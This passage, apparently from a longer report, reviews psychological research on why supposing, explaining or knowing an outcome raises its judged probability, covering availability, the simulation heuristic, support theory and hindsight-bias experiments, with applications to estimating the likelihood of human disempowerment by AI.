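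According to Brewin and Andrews, Pezdek and colleagues tested 145 students and found that imagining a childhood event significantly increased belief that it had happened if the event was highly plausible, but not if it was implausible. The effect of imagining an event therefore seems to depend partly on background beliefs about how the world works.

The evidence for vividness is better with future events, but it comes from only 30 students, tested by Szpunar and Schacter. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most with repetition also reported larger increases in detail, ease and emotional arousal. The correlations were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Emotional arousal had the strongest correlation, which fits with the lack of a clear effect for neutral events. But the researchers did not vary detail and emotion separately, so they can't tell which,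 if either, made the events seem more plausible. Repetition also gave the students more time to work out how each scene could come about.

Imagining a future event without explaining why it would happen therefore probably raises its judged probability by a few percentage points at most, and by less if people have already thought about the event or find it far-fetched. This estimate is a guess because it relies on ratings of confidence about childhood events, which confusion with memory inflates, and on plausibility ratings, which don't convert into probabilities. The estimated effect is well below the 10 to 15 points that explanations added in the experiments described earlier. Vivid stories about AI usually combine images with causes, and on this evidence the causes probably affect people's judgments more than the images do.

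## Why does supposing an outcome raise its judged probability, and when is that a mistake?

Supposing an outcome probably makes it seem more likely because people then think of more reasons for it than for the alternatives. Psychologists have proposed four accounts of how this happens, but the accounts overlap so much that few experiments can distinguish them. The increase is not always a mistake, because finding a convincing path to an outcome can be evidence for it. But it is evidence only if people often fail to find such paths to outcomes that never happen.

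### Reasons that come to mind easily

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples or associations come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Judging by ease of recall usually works because common things are generally easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples come to mind easily.

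Explaining an outcome could raise its judged probability by making reasons for it easier to recall. Someone who has just explained why a team might win can easily recall those reasons a few minutes later, when a researcher asks how likely a win is. They think of many reasons for a win and few for a loss, and don't allow for the fact that most of them came from the exercise. In 1995 Hirt and Markman called this the dominant account of the effect. It implies that the effect should fade as the reasons become harder to recall, and that equally memorable reasons for a rival outcome should cancel it.

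Some events seem so unusual that past cases don't help people judge their probability. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people then make up scenarios leading to the event. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, they judge the event very unlikely, and if many do, or if one is especially compelling, they judge it probable. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. These ideas were speculation, because all ten experiments in the paper used questions whose answers could be counted or calculated.

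### How easily a path reaches the outcome

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) compares judging an outcome by imagining scenarios to running a simulation model. A person picks a target outcome, such as American armed intervention to secure the Saudi oilfields, starts from realistic conditions and sees how easily events could lead there. The person then uses that ease to judge how prone the real world is to produce the outcome. On this account, the plausibility of the path matters more than the number of reasons the person can recall, so an outcome that takes strange coincidences to reach should seem unlikely even after a long attempt to explain it.

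Kahneman and Tversky called a change to a story "downhill" if it makes the story more normal or coherent. They tested whether people prefer such changes by telling 123 students about Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at a junction, and asking them to complete his family's thought "If only...". When he had driven home by an unusual route, 33 answers changed the route and 2 changed the time he left work. When he had left unusually early and taken his normal route, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route. Nobody mentioned that he would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

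They expected the heuristic to cause certain errors, but had no experiments testing this. People would judge a scenario mainly by its weakest link and pay too little attention to the number of links. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the scenario has only a 35% chance overall. People would also underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A plan with 20 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 3%, fails 46% of the time. Finally, people would underestimate the results of slow, incremental change, because satisfying stories depend on dramatic events. Gradual disempowerment would be slow and could happen by many routes, so people who rely on this heuristic might start with too low an estimate of its probability.

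Someone who supposes an outcome must also decide what else to change. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a person supposing a civil war in Saudi Arabia could change only what is needed to include one, or could first revise their whole picture of the country until a civil war is unsurprising. The larger revision could distort later estimates. A person working back from disempowerment might assume weak regulation and passive voters to make that outcome fit, then forget to drop those assumptions when estimating how likely disempowerment is.

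### Treating the outcome as true

According to Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, people temporarily treat the hypothesis they are considering as true and assess how plausibly it can account for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they interpret evidence and what information they look for. For example, if a football team won narrowly last week, someone who assumes it will win again on Saturday may see the result as a sign of composure, while someone who assumes it will lose may see it as a warning. Either way, the evidence appears to fit, and the person doesn't check whether it would fit the other outcome equally well.

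On this account, assuming an outcome is enough to raise its judged probability, even if the outcome is hard to imagine and has no causal story behind it. That would explain why Carroll's students gave similar predictions whether they only imagined an election result or also explained it. But availability could explain this too, if both tasks brought the same reasons to mind.

### Support for an outcome and for its rivals

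Tversky and Koehler set out a more mathematical account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "Homicide" covers the same deaths as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", but the longer description tends to seem more likely. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

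P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The alternative, B, is often just "something else". People tend not to think through everything this covers, so it gets less support than its parts would get together if considered separately. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) represent this loss by multiplying the alternatives' combined support by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. They propose that w falls as support for the focal outcome rises, because someone with a strong case for one answer examines the others less carefully.

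In an invented example with four possible futures, the focal future has a support of 1 and the other three have 3 each, or 9 together.

| Situation | Support for focal outcome | Support for rivals | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals considered one by one | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Rivals lumped together, w = 0.8 | 1 | 7.2 | 12% |
| Explanation doubles focal support, w = 0.8 | 2 | 7.2 | 22% |
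| Explanation doubles focal support, w falls to 0.6 | 2 | 5.4 | 27% |

The last two rows show how explaining an outcome could raise its probability, both by adding to its support and by drawing attention away from its rivals. The second row shows that some inflation can occur before anyone explains anything. If a researcher asked about each of the four futures in turn, and w was 0.8 every time, the answers would be 12% for one and 35% for each of the other three, which adds up to 117%.

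Support theory's formula doesn't specify why explaining an outcome increases its support. Koehler and colleagues allow that support can come from hard data or from an impression based on a heuristic such as availability. The theory is therefore compatible with the other three accounts, which describe how someone might come to see more evidence for one outcome than for another.

### Findings that separate the accounts

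In the disease experiment described earlier, people thought they were less likely to catch an illness that was hard to picture. This result favours the two accounts based on ease and counts against the claim that treating any hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it. A defender of Koehler's account could reply that an illness with vague symptoms also fits the evidence badly, but this reply makes the account harder to test.

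Ease can't be the whole explanation either. De Brigard and colleagues had people repeatedly imagine how events in their own past could have turned out differently. Repetition made these alternatives less novel but also less plausible (summarised in Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017). If familiarity alone made an event seem likely, they should have become more plausible, as the future events in the Boston experiment did. Future events have no known result to compare them with, but De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an alternative past with what really happened, and that repetition makes the differences more obvious.

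There is strong evidence that people neglect rival outcomes. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff about university students who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, participants learned one course the student had taken and judged the probability of one major. The questions paired each of four courses with all four majors. Only 7 of the 115 participants gave probabilities for the four majors that totalled 100% or less. The totals were larger for courses that seem typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for others, such as French literature. People judged each major as if taking statistics made it more likely, though it can't make all four more likely at once.

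The same paper cites similar results from physicians and options traders, so expertise doesn't remove the problem. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) also describes a robust tendency to give higher estimates to more detailed descriptions, and reports that breaking a description into parts raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions in a travel setting.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, note that the probabilities usually add up to 100% when people compare one specific outcome with another. The total exceeds 100% when people compare a specific outcome with a vague group of others. A general preference for whichever outcome the question mentions would not explain this difference.

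Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, studied how many paths people consider. Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, describes one of their stories, in which a firefighter dies on duty and the cause is unclear. Participants estimated the probability of a particular cause, such as smoke inhalation, and listed the thoughts they had while doing so. Those who considered several causes gave the named one a lower probability. A second experiment varied the likelihood of the scenarios people constructed, which also affected the probability people gave the named scenario. Dougherty and colleagues think people narrow down the possibilities by checking each for consistency and looking for leading contenders.

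These results count against any account in which only the ease of imagining the focal scenario matters. But the thought lists are weak evidence of causation, because people who already doubted that smoke was to blame may have looked for more alternatives. Niedermeier adds that smoke inhalation may not have been participants' main explanation to begin with.

The firefighter was also already dead, so the participants were judging the probability of a cause given the outcome. This corresponds to P(R | D), the probability of a route given disempowerment. Thinking of more routes to disempowerment should lower the probability of each one, but gives no reason to lower P(D). It may make disempowerment seem more likely, since people tend to think an event is probable when they can imagine many ways it could happen. To counter the effect on P(D), people would have to think of paths to other futures.

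Other studies disagree on whether adding rival explanations makes each one seem less likely. Niedermeier describes a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. Leaving some reasons off the list raised the probabilities people gave the rest, even though the list included "All other problems". In a 1998 study by McDonald, the average probability of an explanation was about 33% when people saw three equally coherent explanations and about 20% when they saw five. But in murder mysteries that Hastie and Robinson Van Wallendael used in the 1980s, adding new suspects did not reliably reduce belief that the original suspect was guilty. Niedermeier suggests that people treat the first explanation they meet as the default and keep it unless a plausible alternative replaces or discredits it.

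The best-supported part of these accounts therefore seems to be that people neglect rivals to the focal outcome. It is still unclear how much of the explanation effect comes from this neglect and how much from the new reasons people find for that outcome.

### When finding a path is evidence

Someone who rolls a die to decide which future to suppose learns nothing from the result about which future is coming, and supposing an outcome is no more informative than the roll. But people can learn about the outcome's probability from what they find after supposing it. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, calls the relevant principle the law of likelihood: evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis relative to another if the evidence is more likely under the first than under the second.

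Suppose that a state has a prior probability of 10%, meaning its probability before the exercise. A capable team looks for a plausible path to it. If the state is coming, such a team would find one 90% of the time, and if it is not coming, 45% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the state is coming in 100, and the team finds a path in 90 of those. It isn't coming in the other 900, and the team still finds a path in 405. So the team succeeds 495 times, and the state is coming in 90 of them:

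90 / (90 + 405) ≈ 18%

Now suppose that the team would find a path every time if the state were coming and 95% of the time if it were not. It would then succeed in all of the 100 cases and in 855 of the 900:

100 / (100 + 855) ≈ 10.5%

The path may look equally convincing in both examples. The examples differ in how often the team would have found a convincing path anyway, which people can't tell from the path itself. An imaginative team that accepts any coherent story will nearly always find one, so finding one is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the team set a standard that false paths often fail, such as requiring present-day evidence for each step.

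A failed search is also evidence. In the first example, the team fails to find a path in 10 of the 100 cases and 495 of the 900, so a failure should lower the probability from 10% to about 2%. People who would not lower their estimate after a failed search are not justified in raising it much after a successful one.

We can judge the football experiment this way. Explaining a win multiplied the odds neutral students gave it by 1.5 to 1.9. That rise would be justified if students were 1.5 to 1.9 times as likely to find an explanation that good for the eventual winner as for the eventual loser. But they only had to write down some evidence for a win, and the material contained good arguments for both teams, so most of the rise was probably an error.

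A good explanation can also distract people from the prior. Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested 671 Dutch students with several scenarios. In one, an urn held only white balls and a second urn was 67% white and 33% black. Students learned how likely each urn was to have been selected and what colour of ball came out, then rated how well a hypothesis about the urn explained the ball. Their ratings depended on how strongly the colour pointed to the urn, but not on the urn's prior probability. If a white ball appears, the probability that it came from the all-white urn is 33% when the prior is 25%, and 82% when the prior is 75%. Someone who judged probability by the quality of the explanation would miss that difference.

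Supposing an outcome can also correct an estimate that was too low, so a rise in the estimate doesn't by itself show a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Someone who has never considered a larger flood may underestimate its probability, and working out how one could happen might bring their estimate closer to the truth.

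### Three tests for error

Researchers can look for error by adding up probabilities, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%. The neutral students in the football study each rated both teams on a single scale, so no student could break this rule alone. But on the conversions used earlier, those who had explained a Notre Dame win gave Notre Dame a 65 to 69% chance, and those who had explained a Miami win gave Miami a 56 to 58% chance, for a total of 121 to 127%. Both groups had read the same material and differed systematically only in which win they had explained, so at least one group's average must have been too high.

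A total above 100% doesn't show which estimate is wrong. It also doesn't show that explaining caused the excess, because people who guess students' majors give totals above 100% without explaining anything. Researchers therefore still need a comparison group. If each person judges every outcome, they also need at least three outcomes, because two estimates can add up to 100% even when one is inflated. In the second row of the table above, for example, someone who gives the focal future an inflated 12% would give "something else" 88%.

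Another test is whether people's probabilities depend on which outcome they explain first. Two groups that explain the same outcomes in opposite orders have considered the same possibilities, so they should on average reach the same probabilities. In Craig Anderson's experiment, mentioned earlier, people who explained one relationship between risk-taking and firefighting and then the opposite one still leaned towards the first, so their judgments failed this test.

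Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated an order effect by giving people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The products are equal, so the difference alone shows an error. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups were far too low, and averaging their answers would not have helped much. Similarly, people could give identical probabilities in either order and still be wrong.

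The most direct way to test whether the higher probability is a mistake is to see whether accuracy falls, which requires many questions with known answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time, although people were willing to bet money on them. Researchers could compare how often such errors occur among people who had explained an answer and people who had not. If explaining raised confidence and accuracy together, the extra confidence might be justified.

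A moderate bias can be hard to detect in this way. Suppose that people explain a win by a randomly chosen team in each of many evenly matched games. They give that team a 62% chance on average, a comparison group gives it 50%, and half of the chosen teams win. If everyone gives their group's average answer, the average squared error (the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0) is 0.250 for the comparison group and 0.264 for the explainers. Researchers would need many games to distinguish such a small loss of accuracy from chance.

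Work on related tasks suggests that giving reasons can reduce accuracy. Sieck (1999) asked people to judge how well pairs of stories matched as analogies. Those who gave reasons rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and were worse at telling superficial similarities from real analogies. Writing down what they remembered of the stories also raised people's ratings. In two later experiments, Sieck (2007) found that people became less confident and less overconfident when they evaluated each possible answer independently, which suggests that fixing on one answer contributes to overconfidence. Researchers can't check the accuracy of judgments about human disempowerment in this way, but they could do so for shorter-term questions about AI, by asking some forecasters to reason back from an assumed answer and later comparing their accuracy with that of other forecasters.

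## Why do known outcomes come to seem inevitable?

People who know how something turned out tend to reinterpret the earlier facts so that they lead to that result. The result then seems more likely than it would have beforehand, and people struggle to recover their earlier uncertainty. But it usually doesn't seem inevitable. In the original experiments, being told an outcome raised its judged probability by about 11 percentage points on average, and almost nobody called it certain. A large replication published in 2021 found the effect, while a later Brazilian one found little or none.

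### The war between the British and the Gurkhas

Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account contained reasons to expect either side to do well. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains against enemies who ran away, and British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

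The students divided 100% among four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one. The British actually won, so three of these four groups received a false report. The table gives the averages for English-speaking students in Jerusalem, with 20 in each group.

| Outcome | Probability when no outcome was reported | Probability when this outcome was reported |
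|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the war experiment with Hebrew-speaking students, and used the same design for a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and for the cases of two people in psychotherapy. More than 350 students took part, in 24 comparisons between a group that read about an outcome and a group that did not. In all 24, the group that read about the outcome gave it a higher average probability, whether or not the report was true. The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points and averaged 10.8, so the results in the table are larger than usual.

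Only 2.1% of the students who read about an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Almost 30% gave it a probability no higher than the average in the group that had read no outcome. Even the students who believed that the British had won assigned 43% to the other possible outcomes. Fischhoff's phrase "relatively inevitable" is consistent with these results, but later descriptions of the bias often leave out "relatively".

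The doubling of the odds mentioned earlier is an average of multipliers that ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. For example, the probability given to one possible ending of the Atlanta case rose from 11.2% to 30.6%. If assumed outcomes work the same way, people who think disempowerment unlikely might more than double its odds. But regression toward the mean probably explains part of why unlikely outcomes had larger multipliers, because the comparison groups had only about 20 students each.

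### How the same facts took on different meanings

The students also rated how relevant each of the 12 facts in the account was to the outcome, from 1 to 7. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats averaged 5.78 among students who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The ratings went the other way for the campaign's inglorious start, at 4.61 and 5.89 respectively. Both groups could tell a sensible story, either that the British learned from their early failures or that those failures started their defeat.

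Fischhoff thought that when people learn an outcome, they immediately combine it with everything else they know about the situation and try to make a coherent whole. Facts that fit the outcome then seem more important than facts that don't. Because this feels like ordinary understanding, people may not notice that they have changed their minds.

Fischhoff considered two other explanations. People might start from a probability of 100%, since the event did happen, and not lower it enough. Or they might work backward from the outcome to the earlier situation and overlook points where events could have gone differently. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which makes it hard to see where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. The comparison describes backward scenario reasoning almost exactly, but for Fischhoff the idea was an untested conjecture.

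### Trying to ignore the outcome

The students may have misunderstood the question, because they were asked to judge each outcome in light of the information in the passage, and for most of them the passage included the ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore gave 80 students the same cases with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have had they not known it.

In 13 of 16 comparisons, these students still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed students had. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Their relevance ratings also still reflected the outcome. They either didn't realise that it had influenced them or couldn't undo its influence.

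The result varied a lot between cases. In Fischhoff's averages, the increase was only about 1 point for the war in Nepal, compared with about 12 for the other three cases. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to sampling error, but the difference matters for later attempts to repeat the experiment.

In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities had answered. Some first read an outcome and were told that the other students had not known it. On average, they still expected the others to have rated that outcome 8.7 points more likely. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

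### Remembering a better prediction

The same bias can distort people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then said which outcomes they believed had happened.

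For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave. The proportion was 67% after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but the difference was only marginally significant. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which could easily be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may pay less attention to things that fail to happen.

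These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students had originally given some events no chance of happening, and they later believed that 10% of these had happened. But they remembered giving a probability below 30% to very few of the events they thought had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could prevent learning. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers saying 50% may conclude that they should prepare better for events with a 50% chance. They will then be unprepared again when an event they rated at 30% happens.

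Poor memory is not the whole explanation. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had never made predictions to say what they would have predicted before the trips. About two-thirds of them gave mostly higher probabilities to events they thought had happened than the other students had given beforehand. These 64 students had no earlier answer to misremember, so they must have judged the events with the outcomes in mind.

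### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Researchers measure the three parts of hindsight bias described earlier in different ways. They detect memory distortion by comparing the prediction a person remembers with a written record of the original. To measure inevitability, they can ask whether people agree that no other outcome was possible in the circumstances. To measure foreseeability, they ask whether the outcome was easy to predict. A manager whose project has failed might believe that the market made failure unavoidable but that nobody could have predicted it. They would score high on inevitability and low on foreseeability.

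Roese and Vohs think this distinction may explain some contradictory results. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, but others found more. After Israel's 1999 election, for instance, Benjamin Netanyahu's disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. A bad result makes people look for causes, which can make it seem inevitable. People responsible for the result also have a motive to deny that they could have foreseen it, whereas people who only watched have no blame to avoid.

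Nestler, Blank and Egloff reported experiments in 2010 in which the three parts responded to different influences. Roese and Vohs accept the division but call the evidence for it sparse. They also expect the parts to overlap, because someone who feels they knew what would happen will usually think it had to happen.

Someone who reasons back from disempowerment has no successful prediction to boast about or failure to excuse, so the sense of inevitability is the most relevant part of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs link that sense mainly to causal explanation.

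### Outcomes with a cause and outcomes due to chance

Causal model theory explains that link more specifically. According to the theory, people who learn an outcome, especially an unexpected one, search for earlier events that might have caused it and then judge how well those events explain it. If they find a good explanation, the outcome comes to seem inevitable. If they find none, they may think the outcome less likely than they would have without knowing it.

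In 1991, Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie tested the role of causes by adding a reason for the outcome to accounts like Fischhoff's. Some people read that the British had won because of their troops' tight discipline, and they showed the usual hindsight bias. Others read that a sudden downpour, unexpected in the dry season, had changed the course of the fighting, and among them the bias largely disappeared. Both groups knew the result, so knowing it can't have been enough to produce the bias. The storm explains the result but gives no reason to think it was likely from the start.

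A later experiment at Northeastern University shortened the stories to two or three sentences, so readers had few other causes to choose from. In one story, two tribes fought a battle and one of them won. Some of the 150 students also read a relevant fact, such as that the winners had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles. Others read an irrelevant fact, such as that the winners had begun the day by travelling west in 90% of earlier battles. The students had to estimate probabilities as if they did not know the result or the extra fact. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual outcome across four stories.

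| Extra fact in the story | Outcome not reported | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Irrelevant | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| Relevant | 60.3% | 68.8% |

The increase was 8.5 points with a relevant fact and 6.8 points with an irrelevant one. Only the first was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that hindsight bias requires a plausible cause. The results don't really support such a firm conclusion, because groups of 25 students are too small to show that the two increases differ. In a second experiment with another 100 students, reporting an outcome without any extra fact raised its estimated probability by 7.6 points, which fell just short of significance. So knowing the outcome may have some effect by itself.

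The second experiment also produced better evidence for the theory. The researchers reversed the endings, so that the disciplined tribe lost. Students who read about the tribe's discipline and its defeat gave the defeat a probability of 39.3%, while those who read only about the discipline gave it 56.0%. Knowing the outcome had made it seem less likely, presumably because discipline, the only cause given, would be expected to lead to victory.

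Other findings that Roese and Vohs review fit this account. A surprising outcome increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise, and a better story produces more bias. They also describe the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument about why explanations of the past are so convincing. People looking ahead can see that many causes might combine to produce many different results, but in looking back they concentrate on the one result that occurred and trace it to a few causes, so they underestimate the role of chance.

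Thinking about what might have been can make a known outcome seem either less or more inevitable. If a tennis player loses, the thought that she might have won tends to make the defeat seem less inevitable. The thought that she would have won if she had trained harder can make it seem more inevitable, because it also explains why she lost.

On this theory, a story in which competition steadily pushes firms and governments to replace people should make disempowerment seem more likely, because it gives a general cause. A story that depends on a freak accident should have a much weaker effect, even if the outcome is the same. The experiments with battles suggest this prediction, but they don't test it on imagined futures.

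### When an outcome should change someone's mind

Learning what happened can be a good reason to revise a probability. Fischhoff imagined a judge who knew of four earlier wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas had won. If the judge then learned that the Gurkhas had won a fifth, the judge should think them more than 50% likely to win such a war.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a number for cases like this. It applies to someone who starts with no idea how often an event occurs and regards every possible rate as equally likely. With two possible results, the probability that the next case will be a win is:

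(wins so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

Before the fifth war, this is 3/6, or 50%. After it, the probability is 4/7, or about 57%.

The same reasoning shows that doubling the odds need not be a mistake. With four possible outcomes, the rule adds 4 to the number of cases instead of 2, so each outcome starts at 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3. If the first known case ends in a British victory, the probability that the next one will do so becomes 2/5, or odds of 2 to 3. This doubles the odds, which is close to the average multiplier of 1.96 in Fischhoff's first experiment. The students already knew something about wars, so a single new case should have moved them less than this, but the size of the increase alone doesn't show that they were wrong.

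The argument that this is a mistake depends on what the researchers asked. Students in the second experiment had to say how they would have answered without knowing the outcome, and those in the Nixon study had to repeat numbers they had already given. Learning the outcome doesn't change the right answer to either question. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction with a medical case. If a new X-ray clearly shows a tumour, a doctor should use it to decide on treatment, but it doesn't show that another doctor should have spotted the tumour in an earlier, unclear X-ray.

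Mistakes are harder to identify when people judge what someone else believed. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that legal scholars have confused hindsight bias with a rational use of outcomes as evidence about other people's beliefs. Suppose a machine explodes and a juror doesn't know what the factory's manager had seen. An explosion is more likely if the machine had been making strange noises, so the juror can reasonably raise the probability that the manager had some warning. This defence doesn't work well for Fischhoff's third experiment. The students had the same account that the others had read, so they could learn little from the outcome about what the others knew.

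Hindsight bias may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated the populations of countries. Learning the true figures for some countries biased people's memories of their estimates for others, but also improved their estimates for new countries. The people in that study received true information about the world, which someone who merely assumes that humans have lost their influence does not.

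### How large the effect is, and how well it replicates

Studies of hindsight bias use many different scales, so reviewers usually compare them using a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0 means that a person who knows the outcome has an even chance of giving it a higher probability than a person who doesn't, and a d of 0.4 raises that chance to about 61%.

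*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of 0.39. This may be too high, because the average leaves out results for which the reviewers had no effect size, and researchers who find nothing often report less detail. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found an average correlation of 0.17, which the reviewers called small. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the reviews roughly agree.

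Both averages mix different kinds of task. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham noted that almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects, so the average for events such as wars and elections may be smaller. The earlier review found less bias among people who knew the subject, but the later one found no relation between expertise and bias.

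In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average effect size of d = 0.60, well above the averages in the older reviews. They also replicated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on hypothetical outcomes.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect size of d = 0.12, and they concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

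The pooled estimate of 0.12 does not fit its reported range of uncertainty, 0.07 to 0.37, because an estimate normally lies near the middle of its range. If the range is right, the estimate should be about 0.22, which would be a small but real effect. If the estimate and the upper limit are right, the lower limit should be about −0.13, and the result would be compatible with no effect. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found.

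Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. If the Brazilian researchers had divided their participants equally among one uninformed group and four informed groups, each would have had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a d of 0.60 more than 90% of the time. Language isn't an obvious explanation either, since Fischhoff found similar results in Hebrew and English. Seda and colleagues also measured symptoms of depression, but found no significant association with the bias.

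The choice of story could matter more. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the war in Nepal produced almost no hindsight bias, while the other cases produced a good deal. A faithful replication that relied heavily on the war could therefore fail even if people usually show the bias.

FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications that lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The two failures, the study by Seda and colleagues and a 2024 work by Pinto, very probably describe the same data, so it is safer to count one success and one failure. Both extend the experiment to symptoms of depression and report the main result in almost the same sentence. Both also contain the same mistake, writing "p < 0.05", the usual sign of a significant result, next to the statement that there was no significant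 result.

Other recent work supports the effect for harmful events, the kind closest to disempowerment. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. Participants who learned of a harmful outcome thought harm had been more probable than did those who learned of a neutral one.

Some specialists nevertheless think that psychologists have exaggerated how general the bias is. Blank and colleagues reached this view in a 2026 study that Rubin quotes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. They asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Researchers who had preregistered their studies found their results no more or less expected than the others did, whereas hindsight bias might be expected to make results seem more obvious to those without a written prediction.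 This is weak evidence against hindsight bias, because the researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed from the rest in how predictable their results really were.

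## Does an outcome that is only assumed act like one that is known?

An assumed outcome seems to influence people less than one they believe has happened, but explaining the assumed outcome may remove much of that difference. In a 1977 study and a larger replication published in 2021, people who knew an experiment's result thought it more likely to repeat than did people who only assumed it. Setting an event in the past doesn't by itself seem to make people think it more likely. Treating the event as certain does lead them to list more reasons for it, but nobody checked whether those reasons were right.

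### Knowing a result and supposing it

Fischhoff's war experiments compared students who had read an ending with students who had read none, so they can't show whether a supposed ending would have had the same effect as a reported one. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, came closer to testing this. Everyone read about the design of some scientific experiments. One group then learned the first result, while the other only supposed it, and both judged how likely it was to occur again. According to Munnich and colleagues, people who knew the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur.

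The people who knew the result and the people who only supposed it should have agreed. Imagine a coin that is equally likely to be ordinary or to have heads on both sides. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 75%. If the first toss comes up heads, the coin is twice as likely to be double-headed as ordinary, and the chance of heads on the second toss is 5/6, or about 83%. Someone who hasn't seen the first toss but supposes that it came up heads should also say 83% for the second. If the two groups give different answers on average, at least one of them is wrong. Those who know the result may give it too much weight, or those who suppose it may give it too little.

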